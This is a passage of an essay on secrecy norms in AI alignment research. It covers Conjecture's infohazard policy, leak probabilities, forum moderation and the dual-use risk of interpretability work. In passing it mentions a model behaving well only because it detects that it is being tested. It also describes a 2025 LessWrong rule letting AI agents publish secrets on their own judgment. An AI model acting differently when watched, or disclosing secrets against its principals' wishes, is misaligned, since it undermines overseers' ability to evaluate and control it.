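The same is true if AGI is too close for the serial work to be finished. Researchers who expect AGI in five years can't save a 25-year project by keeping quiet. They can only hope the project was unnecessary and get as much of the shareable work done as possible. Soares admitted that "decades" was longer than his own median estimate, but added that he expects humanity to have had more time in the cases where it succeeds.

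AI systems that do alignment research might also shorten the serial work. A piece of it that takes a person 25 years would take three months if an equally good AI system could think 100 times as fast. The speedup has to come from faster thinking, because a million copies at normal speed would still have to wait for each step to finish. But people would need to trust the system's work before alignment was solved, and AI companies could use the same system to speed up capabilities research.

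### If researchers need the most capable models

Another objection is that researchers can't learn much about dangerous AI until something close to it exists. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists this among the reasons people give against slowing down. On this view, the best plan might be to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work.

If that is right, extra years now are worth little. The important period is between the first models worth studying and the first that are too dangerous to study. An idea that brings both dates forward by a month leaves the length of that period unchanged, so withholding it achieves nothing. Withholding an idea would still make sense if it brings only the second date forward, such as a way for those models to improve themselves quickly. That would justify much more secrecy near the end than at the beginning,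 and hardly any about the small models that most outside researchers use.

Soares doubted that anyone would stop in time. He expected several groups to make the same discoveries at once, companies to start keeping secrets too late, thieves to get past their security, and excited people to convince themselves that it was safe to continue. He imagined a capabilities researcher replying that even a few years would be enough, because thousands of talented people would join in once they had a dangerous AI in front of them. Soares answered that this assumes alignment needs little serial work. His case against waiting for better models therefore depends, like the rest of his argument, on the uncertain claim that alignment needs a lot of serial work.

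### How alignment would get solved

Many readers who commented on Leake's post, which drew 61 comments, asked how anyone would solve alignment if nobody published. Leake answered that it would be harder but not impossible, and that the present situation, in which people casually post research that helps companies, is worse. Leake knew of no good system for sharing research privately, and suggested that people who struggled to keep their ideas to themselves stop thinking about AI and take up a computer game.

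Commenters found this unsatisfying. One asked how new researchers could establish themselves without publishing anything. Another thought that extra time helps only if people spend it on useful work, and that much less would get done if everyone worried about AI catastrophe stopped publishing. Leo Gao thought Leake greatly underestimated how hard it is to find an idea that improves AI capabilities much, or to persuade anyone that it works.

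Soares's argument is also hard to use in support of Leake's rule. If alignment needs new generations of researchers who learn a half-finished theory and then replace it, somebody has to teach them the theory. Small private groups could do some of the teaching, but more slowly and for fewer people. In the toy model, alignment would be worse off if a rule of silence delayed AGI by two years but lengthened the longest piece of work by three, from 25 years to 28.

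Leake's position was milder than the title of the post suggests. When a commenter said that researchers should publish anything they expect to help alignment more than capabilities, Leake agreed. The post was meant to make people consider the question, Leake explained, because some publish without thinking about it and others overestimate the benefits. Leake also named several kinds of research that tend to be good to publish, mostly mathematical work on what goals an AI should have and on how idealised agents reason. Soares made a similar exception for theoretical work on agents, as long as researchers held back any large advance that was especially likely to shorten timelines. He thought theoretical work made more progress on the part of the problem that has to be solved in sequence, and that companies were paying less attention to it.

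These are reasonable grounds, but both exceptions cover the kind of research that Leake's and Soares's own organisations did. One commenter replied to Leake that even using the word "agency" about AI helps capabilities a little.

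## The case for sharing only within trusted groups

Leake knew of no good way to share research privately, but others had already tried to design one. They wanted useful ideas to reach only researchers who would not use them to make AI more capable. A researcher with an idea that could speed up AI could then get help from colleagues without also giving the idea to AI companies.

Conjecture worked out the most detailed rules a few months after Connor Leahy and two others founded it. The company ran experiments on large language models and expected some of its staff to come across ways of making the models more capable.

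### Conjecture's rules

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, applied to employees, interns and collaborators. It covered information that could speed up AGI, but not information that would merely embarrass the company. Each project had one of three levels.

- Secret: only people on a written list may know about the project. The list can include outsiders.
- Private: members of certain groups may know, such as the staff of Conjecture and of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Conjecture included this level because it could not formally track every exchange of ideas, but it told staff to use it sparingly, since making information either public or secret was clearer.
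- Public: anyone may know, though staff should still use some discretion.

Conjecture preferred to classify whole projects rather than individual ideas, because one secret project is easier to keep track of than a hundred secret ideas. It accepted that this would also restrict some harmless material.

At Conjecture, every secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and what they were free to tell others. The company admitted that the document was itself a small security risk. Staff were to share information about these projects aloud rather than in writing where possible. Ideally, they would not know how many secret projects the company had.

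Leahy, the chief executive, was the infohazard coordinator, the one person who knew every secret. Anyone could ask him to start a project as a secret, and he needed a good reason to refuse. Any new project that might conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as a secret. Conjecture gave a few examples of dangerous information but otherwise left the judgement to Leahy and the project leaders. One reader complained that the policy set out procedures but didn't help anyone work out whether an idea was dangerous.

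Loosening the restrictions took more effort than imposing them. A member who wanted to let one more person into a secret had to speak to the project leader and then give the other members a chance to object. Leahy settled any disagreement, and he could veto the newcomer even if everyone else agreed. A secret project could become private only if Leahy and every member consented. A private project could become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders, and gave Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of people it had in mind. The version on the company's own website, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), has no such list, and it is unclear whether any of the four agreed to serve.

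Conjecture would immediately fire anyone who leaked a secret on purpose, including executives. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and everyone entrusted with the secret could see how he reached his decision. If Leahy was the suspect, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would decide. Conjecture expected mistakes and wanted staff to report them quickly. It advised them not to tell their romantic partners about secret projects, since everyone on a project would then have to wonder about everyone else's partner. It also thought that stressed or isolated people were more likely to reveal secrets, and considered ensuring that nobody worked only on secret projects.

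### How quickly secrets leak

Conjecture kept secrets from its own staff because, as it put it, "trust does not scale". Suppose each of *n* people keeps all the company's secrets with probability *p*, and their lapses are independent. The probability that all of them do so is

*p*^*n*.

In a group of 30 people, the chance that nobody leaks is 74% if each person is 99% reliable, 21% if each is 95% reliable and 4% if each is 90% reliable. Conjecture had no evidence about which of these rates was realistic. Raising the chance to 90% would require each person to be about 99.65% reliable. The same arithmetic applies to the unilateralist's curse, where the outcome depends on the most optimistic person instead of the least discreet one.

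Dividing the staff into small groups limits the damage from a leak, though it doesn't make one less likely. Suppose 30 people who are each 95% reliable work on six secret projects, five to a project, and know only about their own. The chance that nobody leaks anything is still 21%, but each project has a 77% chance of staying secret, and one person's lapse exposes only one project. The division didn't limit what Leahy could leak, because he knew about every project.

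The calculation treats every lapse as equally bad. An engineer who tells a friend about her work hasn't told an AI company, and the friend may not understand it or care. The calculation also leaves out time, although Conjecture noted that people find it easier to keep a secret for a month than for ten years.

Requiring unanimous consent reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most cautious member decides for everyone. If each member of a project would agree to release a harmless result with probability 90%, a group of five will release it 59% of the time and a group of ten only 35% of the time. A commenter noted that secrecy would become harder to relax as more people learned the secret. People who think a leak could be catastrophic may accept the unanimity rule, but it will also keep a good deal of useful safety research from the people who need it.

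### Wentworth's lighter rules

Wentworth, an alignment theorist, had given Conjecture feedback on its policy. In 2022 he also set out his own principles for deciding how private to keep alignment research, and these require much less formal procedure than Conjecture's policy. He said he did not much trust his own judgement about security and asked for criticism.

Wentworth observed that nobody cares about most research. The typical paper gets almost no citations, and most of those come from people who haven't read it properly. People who build AI systems have particular reason to ignore theory, because plausible ideas are common in their field and most don't work. Even a good idea usually takes months of further effort. An impressive demonstration or an author's reputation is what gets their attention. He concluded that theorists mostly needn't worry about privacy if they don't publish impressive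 demonstrations, aren't well known outside alignment, and aren't working on something that would directly improve capabilities by a lot.

If an idea would directly improve capabilities, obscurity isn't enough, because one curious reader might try it and show everyone that it works. Wentworth's policy was not to publish such an idea and possibly not to tell anyone. In most cases, he expected the secrecy to last only until the researcher had tested the idea on something small and found that it didn't matter much. He thought researchers needed to guard against spies only if an idea would produce very large gains at once and a spy agency was likely to notice it.

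Wentworth was also less confident than Conjecture about trusted groups. He wrote that nobody can reliably tell a safe AI program from a dangerous one, and that alignment researchers are no better at it than other people and not especially careful about what they run. But he thought it less risky to tell other alignment researchers about an idea if the aim is only to stop it from spreading publicly, because passing it on would damage their reputations. He disagreed with Conjecture more plainly about ideas that are already public. He thought it was probably fine to mention them again, while Conjecture wanted to hide even its interest in a published technique for training networks faster.

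One commenter persuaded Wentworth that his argument might hold for ordinary engineers, who follow whatever is popular, but not for a pioneer with a new plan for building AGI. Someone trying to build the first rocket would search obscure papers on heat-resistant tiles rather than read news about faster trains. Wentworth agreed that such a pioneer might well look for work on abstraction, which Wentworth studies, and would find his because so little existed.

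Another commenter thought that relying on obscurity was self-defeating, because research can help with alignment only if the people who build AGI eventually use it. Wentworth replied that the work doesn't have to be famous, because people who think hard about alignment will know what to look for. This partly answers the objection, but he had just accepted that a pioneer in capabilities would know what to look for too. His rules seem reasonable for most theoretical work, largely because most of it has little effect on capabilities, but they offer much less protection for the rare result that has a large effect.

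### Sharing beyond one organisation

Conjecture's rules give little help to a researcher who works alone. She belongs to none of the groups that may hear about private projects, so she depends on someone adding her to the list for a secret one. In one example from Conjecture's guidance for staff, an employee at an informal event meets someone whose idea is close to a secret project. The employee may not discuss the project but may find out how far the other person has got. A lone researcher could therefore tell Conjecture her idea without learning that anyone there was working on it. Under Wentworth's principles, she needs nobody's permission, but she must decide alone whether her idea is dangerous, and if it looks dangerous enough, she can't ask anyone about it.

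A LessWrong user called porby tried to solve this problem in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination* (2022). In one example, an independent researcher finds a trick that makes a small model learn remarkably fast and also behave better. Other safety researchers might be able to use it, but she has no close contacts in the field, and telling the wrong person could bring AGI much closer. In another, an employee of a large company finds a result useful for alignment. The company doesn't want to pursue it but won't release it, because doing so might reveal future products.

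porby proposed a central hub to which anyone could submit questions, data or whole papers. Submitting would be easy and reading would be hard. Each item would have its own access requirements, and only a handful of people could see the most sensitive ones. Readers would sign confidentiality contracts, so that companies had some legal protection. Since the independent researcher couldn't search the hub herself, people with access would have to read what she sent, tell her if she was repeating someone else's work, and put her in touch with others.

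*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* suggests a simpler arrangement, in which the best researchers all join one organisation that is open on the inside and closed to the outside. It criticises MIRI for not having lived up to this role. One drawback of the arrangement is that independent researchers would have to get a job at the organisation. Another is the risk of leaks. By Conjecture's arithmetic, an organisation of 100 people who know everything, each 99% reliable, has only a 37% chance of keeping all its secrets.

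In 2023 Soares encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work closed if they began to understand AI systems well enough to advance capabilities significantly. He said he would endorse a network of people from different organisations who shared freely with one another and had promised not to use what they learned to advance capabilities. An independent researcher would have to do little more than make that promise. But Soares did not explain how people would join or what would happen to someone who broke the promise.

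A large trusted group could easily leak. If all of the roughly 600 full-time technical safety researchers joined, and each had a 99.9% chance of keeping the group's ideas secret, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one of them leaked something. The group could still be worth having, because an idea that leaks after two years reaches AI companies two years later than if its author had published it, and safety researchers can use it in the meantime.

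### Deciding whom to trust

Under all these plans, someone has to decide who is trustworthy. At Conjecture, that was mostly Leahy and the people who already knew each secret. The four outsiders Conjecture had in mind to approve publication were prominent alignment researchers who had all commented on the policy before it came out. They might have disagreed with one another, since Christiano and Yudkowsky had been arguing about AI since at least 2013. But all four already took the danger seriously, and someone who thought it was exaggerated was unlikely to be considered as a reviewer.

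Conjecture sensibly let one person, Leahy, know every secret so that he could notice when two projects duplicated each other or the company as a whole was heading in a bad direction. A commenter from Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, thought Leahy would find it very hard to plan well if he couldn't discuss the full picture with anyone, and suggested that two people should know all the secrets. The commenter also expected delays, because outside reviewers tend to take months over something that should take days, and a busy coordinator can hold up a project by being slow to say who may hear about it.

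An AI safety researcher and a non-technical co-author, both anonymous, raised a more serious concern in *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023): Conjecture's staff might not know that some projects existed, so they could not easily judge the company's strategy or tell whether it was adding to the danger from AI. The critics also believed that Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn the policy. Leahy had changed his mind about openness before. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he had co-led EleutherAI, a group that released some of the earliest open-source large language models, including one in February 2022. Five months later, Conjecture published its secrecy rules. He may have been right both times, but other organisations could rely on the rules only while they trusted him. Conjecture called a draft of the critique a "hit piece" and did not answer it point by point.

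Sharing only within trusted groups is hard for newcomers, because nobody has any reason to trust them yet. Someone who had been doing research for only a few days asked porby how to get feedback on ideas that might be dangerous. porby suggested asking in public about safe or well-known topics, meeting people through training programmes, and sending polite messages to researchers. For anything else, one strategy was not to work on it, and porby had dropped several lines of research for that reason. This advice is practical, but an outsider who follows it may give up on a dangerous idea that would have helped with alignment. Private groups also get less criticism of their work, and their members get less public credit for it.

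Within a company, the threat of dismissal gives people some reason to keep quiet. Between organisations, Conjecture said that trust relied mostly on people knowing that leaking an agreed secret would permanently ruin their reputation. It thought this was enough while the field was small. Reputation probably does deter deliberate leaks, at least when others can find out who was responsible. With private projects they often won't be able to, because nobody has a full list of who knows, and most sharing happens in conversation. If an AI company later uses the same idea, its own staff may have thought of it independently. Reputation also does little to prevent honest mistakes, or to restrain someone who joins an AI company and quietly uses what they know. porby thought a rival would find it much easier to hire a senior researcher than to steal files. The field has roughly doubled since 2022,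 so fewer of its members know one another, and this deterrent has presumably weakened.

### What became of the plans

In *Conjecture* (November 2022), Leahy, Black and colleagues looked back on the company's first eight months. Its policy on sharing ideas was binding on all employees. Many people and organisations had expressed support for the policy, but none had publicly committed to a similar one, and the company knew of only one that had done so privately. Conjecture had hoped that organisations with matching rules could talk more freely, which would require more than one or two organisations to adopt them.

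By then Conjecture was also moving into products. It thought the usual funders of alignment research could not pay for its plans, so it set up a product arm, Lemma Labs, and began building demonstrations. Leahy and colleagues said the company would keep dangerous information siloed and would not advance the state of the art for the sake of a product. They also decided to publish other research faster and with less polish, because they had found that interpretability researchers knew a lot from short experiments they had never written up. One reader worried that the products would add to the hype about AI. A secrecy policy can't prevent that, because a company can keep its code secret and still show competitors that something is possible and profitable. The danger was probably slight in this case, since Conjecture's first product turned speech into text and the anonymous critics thought it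 no more powerful than free software.

The policy seems to have still been in force in 2023, when Conjecture took up a new research direction: building AI systems that reason in steps like a person's. Conjecture withheld many of the details as possible infohazards. The critics found the plan hard to assess and suggested that Conjecture show those details to a few trusted outside researchers.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down, and he joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns about the extinction risk from AI. When the policy first appeared, a reader asked for an update after about six months, but Conjecture doesn't appear to have published a full account of how the rules worked, such as how many projects were secret, whether any leaked, or whether outside reviewers ever voted on one. Now that the company is closing, it can't deter leaks by threatening to dismiss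 staff, so its remaining secrets depend on their goodwill and the nondisclosure agreements it asked them to sign.

porby's hub did not get that far. porby described the idea to about a dozen people in the field, who said that it might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem that any of them actually had. There were "zero enthusiastic takers" for the job of reading submissions and connecting people. porby concluded that the hub would need to pay trusted and knowledgeable people to do this instead of research, which seemed a questionable use of them. The people porby asked probably already had colleagues in whom they could confide, while the independent researchers who needed the hub were in no position to run it.

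Another researcher then proposed a single shared workspace, hosted by a safety lab, whose members would sign agreements about confidentiality and publishing. porby thought this was more practical but wanted to know how the lab would vet members and decide what to keep private. There is no public sign that anyone built the workspace or the network Soares had in mind. Researchers do share unpublished work privately, by passing documents to people they know.

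## What forum users and moderators expect of one another

A researcher who has nobody to send a document to will probably post her idea on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, where much alignment research first appears. The same team runs both sites. When the AI Alignment Forum launched in 2018, only 50 to 100 people could post on it directly. Anyone could read it, and everything on it also appeared automatically on LessWrong. The vetting only controls who can post, so an engineer at an AI company can read a new post as soon as any alignment researcher can.

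Neither site has a published rule against posting capability ideas. Any restraint comes from custom, which several people have tried to make more definite.

### What the written rules cover

LessWrong's guide for new users lists three rules against cheating: members may not create extra accounts to vote for themselves, open new accounts to get around the moderators, or ask people for votes. Moderators also check the quality of each newcomer's first post before it appears, and they hold posts about AI to a particularly high standard. They became stricter in April 2023, when many people were arriving to talk about AI. In LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, a moderator drafted a list of common reasons for rejecting a post, which included bad arguments, unclear writing and ignorance of earlier discussions, but not danger.

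This kind of moderation does little to contain capability ideas, because it stops muddled ideas but lets clear, well-argued ones through. The moderators also publish rejected posts, without the author's name, on a public page.

The Alignment Forum is just as open about content. Its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* says members are welcome to post anything they would mention to a colleague in their lab. At Conjecture, by contrast, staff could tell colleagues a good deal that they could tell nobody else. *Welcome new contributors* explained in 2015 that an older forum for MIRI's style of research excluded general advances in AI and machine learning, but only to keep the discussion focused. In a survey of 34 early Alignment Forum users, the average respondent wanted to see a technical idea with no bearing on alignment only once every few months. An idea that helps both alignment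 and capabilities would be on topic at either forum.

Moderators have some discretion. LessWrong's team has reserved the right, "to a very limited degree", to remove material that seriously threatens the site's values, mission or culture. The team expected to consider removal extremely rarely, and thought it could usually unlist a post instead, so that only people with a link would find it. In the site's early years, Yudkowsky tried to write down the rules he had been applying informally. Readers' comments on *Meta deletion policy* show that his list had a clause about information hazards and another about topics that moderators had asked people to stop discussing. One commenter thought the second clause made all the others more or less redundant.

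LessWrong's *Information Hazards* index page still has a note saying the label is for discussing such hazards and "not for actual Information Hazards themselves". The note covers only what people file under that label, which an author with a new training trick would have no reason to use. The EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement that runs on LessWrong's software, went further until April 2022. Its guide listed "information hazards that concern us" among the things moderators discouraged and might delete. The guide also committed moderators to telling authors about any removal and discussing whether a revised version would be acceptable.

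LessWrong's most explicit rule about secrets applies to AI agents and favours disclosure. Under a 2025 policy, an AI agent normally needs a human co-author who vouches for what it posts. It may post alone if it has information that isn't widely known and has good reason to believe that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely, even if somebody wants the information kept secret. If it is unsure whether the information would do good or harm, it should contact a moderator. The guide for new users has no equivalent advice for people.

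### When a moderator would take a post down

In March 2020 someone asked Ben Pace, a LessWrong administrator, whether he should delete a post that criticised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for its response to the coronavirus. The worry was that readers who lost faith in the agency might later ignore its advice and die. Pace refused and published his reasons in *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*.

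Pace pointed out that people often publish damaging information for good reasons. He sometimes put his home address on public Facebook events so his friends could find the party, even though this also helped burglars. He knew of two kinds of information that biological risk specialists agreed on suppressing: designs, even rough ones, for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses that an adversary could attack now.

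If someone posted a pathogen design, Pace would move it back into the author's drafts, talk to the author, and introduce them to people who had thought about the problem. If the author didn't care about the danger, Pace would keep the design off LessWrong permanently, because search engines rank the site highly. He considered public criticism of a government agency completely different because, although it might lead to deaths, it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe. He also thought open criticism would save more lives in the long run.

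One commenter replied that Pace had answered the wrong complaint. The critics had objected that the post was full of errors and encouraged uninformed people to ignore official advice, and nobody had said it would end the world. A critic also complained that the authors had seen that the post might be harmful, decided for themselves that the risk was small, and published without consulting anyone. The critic called this a plain case of the unilateralist's curse. Pace disagreed, saying this wasn't a post that 95% of people thought harmful and 5% thought good.

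Pace left AI capabilities out of the discussion, except to say that LessWrong's engineers had thought about ways to publish such material in stages and that he had considered how the site could let people vet it privately. LessWrong doesn't appear to have built anything specifically for this. Authors can share an unpublished draft with people they choose, which helps if they already know whom to ask.

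Pace's reasons don't make clear what he would do about a capability idea. He seems to have relied on two tests: whether the information could contribute to an existential catastrophe, and whether specialists agree that it should be suppressed. Many people on LessWrong think that AI progress could lead to human extinction, so a large enough advance might meet the first test. It would probably fail the second, because safety researchers have reached no such agreement. Pace also came to doubt one of his own examples. He first listed advice on escaping a quarantine as something he would remove, then added a note saying that the case was less clear than he had thought.

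### What people do without a rule

The most common custom is to leave out risky details. In his 2020 post, Pace gave no current examples of dangerous biological information and used an old one that no longer applied. Conjecture did much the same with its 2023 research direction. Nobody knows how much people withhold, because readers can't count the posts that people decided not to write.

Requests to take a post down are easier to see. In the clearest example, which concerned the CDC rather than AI, the moderator refused. In AI, people have mostly argued with authors in public, as they did in 2023 over language-model agents, or appealed to everyone at once, as Leake did in 2024. Public objections to a dangerous idea bring it more readers, because LessWrong's homepage shows posts that have new comments. A private message to the author avoids this.

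People who reject the custom can say so. In *My Mental Model of Infohazards*, MadHatter (2023) argued against such caution on the grounds that nothing can be very dangerous if everybody knows how it works. A commenter replied that MadHatter had assumed the point in dispute without arguing for it. The post stayed up, though the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes also challenged it at length in the comments.

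Users have repeatedly asked how to handle potentially dangerous ideas carefully. In November 2022, Roman Leventov asked what the best current infohazard policy was for AGI safety research. In June 2023, another user asked "How not to write the Cookbook of Doom?", and in October 2024, a third asked how to find other people who had come across the same potential infohazard without revealing it to the public. None of these questions drew more than six comments. The usual advice is to ask someone trustworthy in private first, which is sensible, but the user in 2024 was asking how to find such a person.

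### Kosoy's call for shared guidelines

In September 2020, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, published a post called *Needed: AI infohazard policy*. It started from the premise that if AI is dangerous, research into AI might be dangerous too. Kosoy wanted alignment researchers to debate the matter publicly and agree on guidelines for their own results. ArnoldIT's *Infohazards* (2020), a blog's summary of the post, misread it as a call for computer scientists and governments to discuss how to control AI.

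One commenter thought the wider machine-learning community had to help decide what to withhold. The commenter argued that people become defensive about their work when outsiders push guidelines on them, and that it would be unwise for safety researchers to make the decision alone when it affected so many others. The commenter also pointed to literature on how other fields, such as nuclear and biological weapons research, handle dangerous information.

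Kosoy replied that alignment researchers would be writing the guidelines for themselves. The wider AI community didn't share her assumptions about risk, and she thought most of what it did was harmful, so she didn't expect it to accept such guidelines and didn't much want its opinion. She worried more about that community than about the general public, because its members were the people she wanted to withhold things from. She considered persuading them to adopt their own guidelines a separate job for somebody else. She had skimmed the literature and thought it looked useful, but as far as she could tell, it didn't offer concrete procedures.

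Kosoy's answer is reasonable in one respect, since people who want to be careful don't need permission from people who don't. But the two communities already overlapped. From the start, members of the AI Alignment Forum included researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, who would have been asked to keep ideas from their own colleagues. Guidelines that ignored their employers would have put them in a difficult position, and excluding them would have cut off a large part of the field.

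Another participant suggested starting smaller, with a page of tools and articles and a list of trusted people who had offered to give feedback in confidence. This would have answered the question users were still asking four years later. It would also have avoided most of the disagreement, since the people on the list could have held different views about which ideas were dangerous.

The forums never adopted shared guidelines. In July 2022 Conjecture observed that people on the forum had written a lot about infohazards, but very few posts offered a policy that anyone could follow. Kosoy was among those who gave feedback on Conjecture's own attempt at one. When Leventov asked his question later that year, one person suggested in reply that guidelines were missing because people who value the pursuit of truth dislike anything that resembles censorship. Pace's post gives this explanation some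 support, since he ended his argument by quoting Bostrom's warning that norms of truthful reporting are fragile and that convenient exceptions could damage them.

### Ruthenis's rule for ideas heard from others

In December 2023 Thane Ruthenis proposed a rule for a narrower problem. Suppose one alignment researcher tells another about an idea and says it may be an exfohazard, but the listener thinks it is irrelevant or so obvious that everybody already knows it. The rule addresses whether the listener may write a LessWrong post explaining why the idea doesn't matter.

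Ruthenis proposed that alignment researchers should not share information that is exfohazardous (dangerous if it spreads) on someone else's model of how AI might cause a catastrophe, even if they think the model is wrong. Researchers have very different models, and Ruthenis argued that someone's is roughly right but probably looks unconvincing to nearly everyone else. If researchers feel free to share whatever is harmless on their own model, either the ideas that really are dangerous will leak, because most people who hear them won't see the danger, or researchers will learn to confide only in people who already agree with them, and the field will split into echo chambers.

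Ruthenis makes an exception to this rule. People may discuss an idea freely if they already knew it or later discover it through their own research. Without the exception, in his example, a stranger in the street could forbid all mention of birds. The rule then covers only what people know because another alignment researcher told them, so telling them something doesn't make them more likely to spread it.

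The rule could greatly reduce the unilateralist's curse. If publishing an idea would be harmful and each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it would be good, then someone who confides in nine colleagues has about a 79% chance of telling at least one who would publish it. If all nine follow Ruthenis's rule, none of them will publish the idea.

A commenter called Ruthenis's policy terrible. If Alice told the commenter about her research and Bob, who had nothing to do with it, thought it was dangerous, the commenter would apparently have to keep quiet. He argued that because some people think almost everything is exfohazardous (dangerous to spread), any worried stranger could stop him from sharing what he had been told. Another reader answered that only Alice's opinion counted, because she was the one who had told him. Ruthenis confirmed this and blamed his own wording for the confusion.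 The commenter then accepted the rule, but thought it followed from the ordinary good manners of not repeating what people tell you if they wouldn't want you to.

He also restated it more exactly, saying that if someone who thinks an idea is dangerous tells you about it, and you wouldn't otherwise have known it before time *t*, you must not tell anyone before *t*. Another commenter had suggested much the same thing, so that someone who would have found the idea a week later, for example, would only have to keep quiet for a week. But that commenter wasn't sure how well this would work in practice. Few people can estimate *t* reliably, and an idea tends to look obvious once you've heard it. Ruthenis raised the related problem that someone might half-consciously follow a line of research because of what they had heard, rediscover the idea, and sincerely believe they had found it independently.

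Even as Ruthenis meant it, the rule has drawbacks. A listener who is confident an idea is harmless can't explain why in public, so a mistaken fear may last longer. Some researchers might prefer not to hear the idea at all, so they can still write about related topics. The rule also doesn't stop the person who had the idea from posting it, since she didn't learn it from anyone else.

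## The case for deciding result by result, as argued over interpretability

Someone who makes a discovery herself still has to decide whether to publish it. People who would judge each result separately have used interpretability as their test case. Gradient descent sets the numbers inside a neural network, so nobody chooses what each one does. An interviewer for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, described this as growing AI models rather than designing them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the numbers to work out what a model is doing and why.

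Alignment researchers want to know why a model behaves as it does because it could behave well for bad reasons, such as having detected that someone is testing it. But an engineer who understands why a network works may also see how to build a better one. The researcher who noticed redundant components in a language model had found something that could serve both purposes.

### Comparing the two effects

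In April 2023 two researchers asked on the AI Alignment Forum whether the field should publish mechanistic interpretability research. They concluded that no general rule would work and that the decision should depend mainly on how easily a result advances alignment compared with how much it could advance capabilities. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* applies the same comparison to RLHF.

They saw three ways in which interpretability could speed up AI. A study might directly find a change that makes networks more capable, though they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had found one. Interpretability tools might let engineers test changes faster. Or a finding might give somebody else an idea. This had already happened with two papers on new model designs, whose authors confirmed that interpretability work was a core motivation.

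The two researchers thought basic discoveries about how networks work were the riskiest to publish, because they could change how people design and train models. Their example was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has components. A breakthrough there could greatly improve understanding of models, but might also cut the computation needed to run them by a factor of ten. They were less worried about probes, simple detectors trained to read a concept from a network's internal activity. Publishing one more example of a known mechanism seemed to carry very little risk.

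They recommended sharing more dangerous results with fewer people. The possible audiences, from smallest to largest, were a few trusted people given a private document, readers of the alignment forums, readers of public preprints, and the audience of a large conference. Results that could greatly advance AI capabilities would go only to the trusted people at first, and those with little potential to do so could go to everyone. The two researchers advised caution by default, because nobody can unpublish a paper, but they told beginners not to worry much about a first project.

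They suspected that a result's potential to advance capabilities was proportional to its usefulness for alignment. If that were exactly true, the ratio would be the same for every result, and comparing the two effects would never help anyone decide which results to hold back. The scheme is useful only if some kinds of work advance capabilities much more than alignment, or the reverse. They also expected a few results to account for most of the harm and most of the benefit.

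The people they consulted disagreed. One thought it was plainly good to publish almost all interpretability research. Stephen Casper observed that techniques for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse, and thought it might be especially important to publish those techniques. Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, cared more about which projects people chose, since most research that would do harm if published probably wasn't worth doing. He thought it reasonable to ask whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher, but said that tracing the indirect effects was too hard and that trying to would paralyse people.

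### What happens if the research succeeds

Soares had published *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) shortly before that post appeared. He supported interpretability and thought it was one of the best areas for large numbers of people to work on. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But he expected interpretability, like any real science of how AI systems think, to produce serious capability improvements before it solved alignment. He thought researchers would need to start working privately before those improvements arrived, perhaps in the closed network he favoured. He added that anyone campaigning for secrecy should start with open capabilities research, which he considered a much bigger problem.

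On this view, the fact that interpretability has been harmless so far is only weak evidence that it will stay harmless. Lucius Bushnaq, another researcher consulted for the April post, argued this more strongly. He thought alignment probably required people to understand language models well enough to write one by hand that was roughly as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He expected that much understanding to bring large capability gains, because he saw little sign that existing designs, which people had found largely by guesswork, were near the limit of what the hardware allowed.

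Soares didn't say how researchers would know when to stop publishing. One commenter suggested stopping once they feel they are really getting somewhere, but different people will feel that at very different times. In a separate discussion, someone asked whether a researcher should release a tool that could explain an entire network. The reply was that the main reason to publish interpretability research is to encourage more of it, and a field with such a tool would have little left to do. Secrecy might therefore hold the field back less near the end than it does now, which is an advantage of waiting.

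Another commenter on Soares's post thought that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine that a single great insight will solve interpretability. The commenter thought that success depends instead on good software, which will improve only when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix it. The commenter would accept AI being six months further along in five years' time if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. A third commenter had doubted that interpretability led to capability advances, which seemed to come from people tinkering with designs, but now thought that researchers might look to interpretability for ideas instead, because models were growing larger and tinkering more expensive.

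Nanda's team has since moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that the team now prefers methods it can test on today's models. If other teams do the same, the deep understanding that worried Soares and Bushnaq is probably further away than it seemed in 2023.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The most cited case began with a weakness in transformers, the design behind most language models. Transformers use components called attention heads to look back at earlier words. Attention compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead carry a running summary forward from word to word, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. But in 2022 they were noticeably worse than transformers at language.

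In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which A was followed by B earlier and the head predicts B when A appears again. For instance, if a story has mentioned "Doctor Okafor" and the word "Doctor" appears again, an induction head makes "Okafor" more likely to come next.

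This takes two attention heads in different layers. The first copies information about each word into the model's representation of the next word, so the representation of "Okafor" includes the information that "Doctor" came before it. When "Doctor" reappears, the second head uses that information to find "Okafor" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Olsson and colleagues argued that such heads play a major part in language models' general ability to learn from the text they are given.

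In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this finding to test what state space models lacked. They trained small two-layer models on two artificial tasks. In the first, a marker appears twice in a string of 30 symbols, and the model must give the symbol that followed its first appearance. The second, associative recall, uses several pairs of symbols. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, the right answer is 2.

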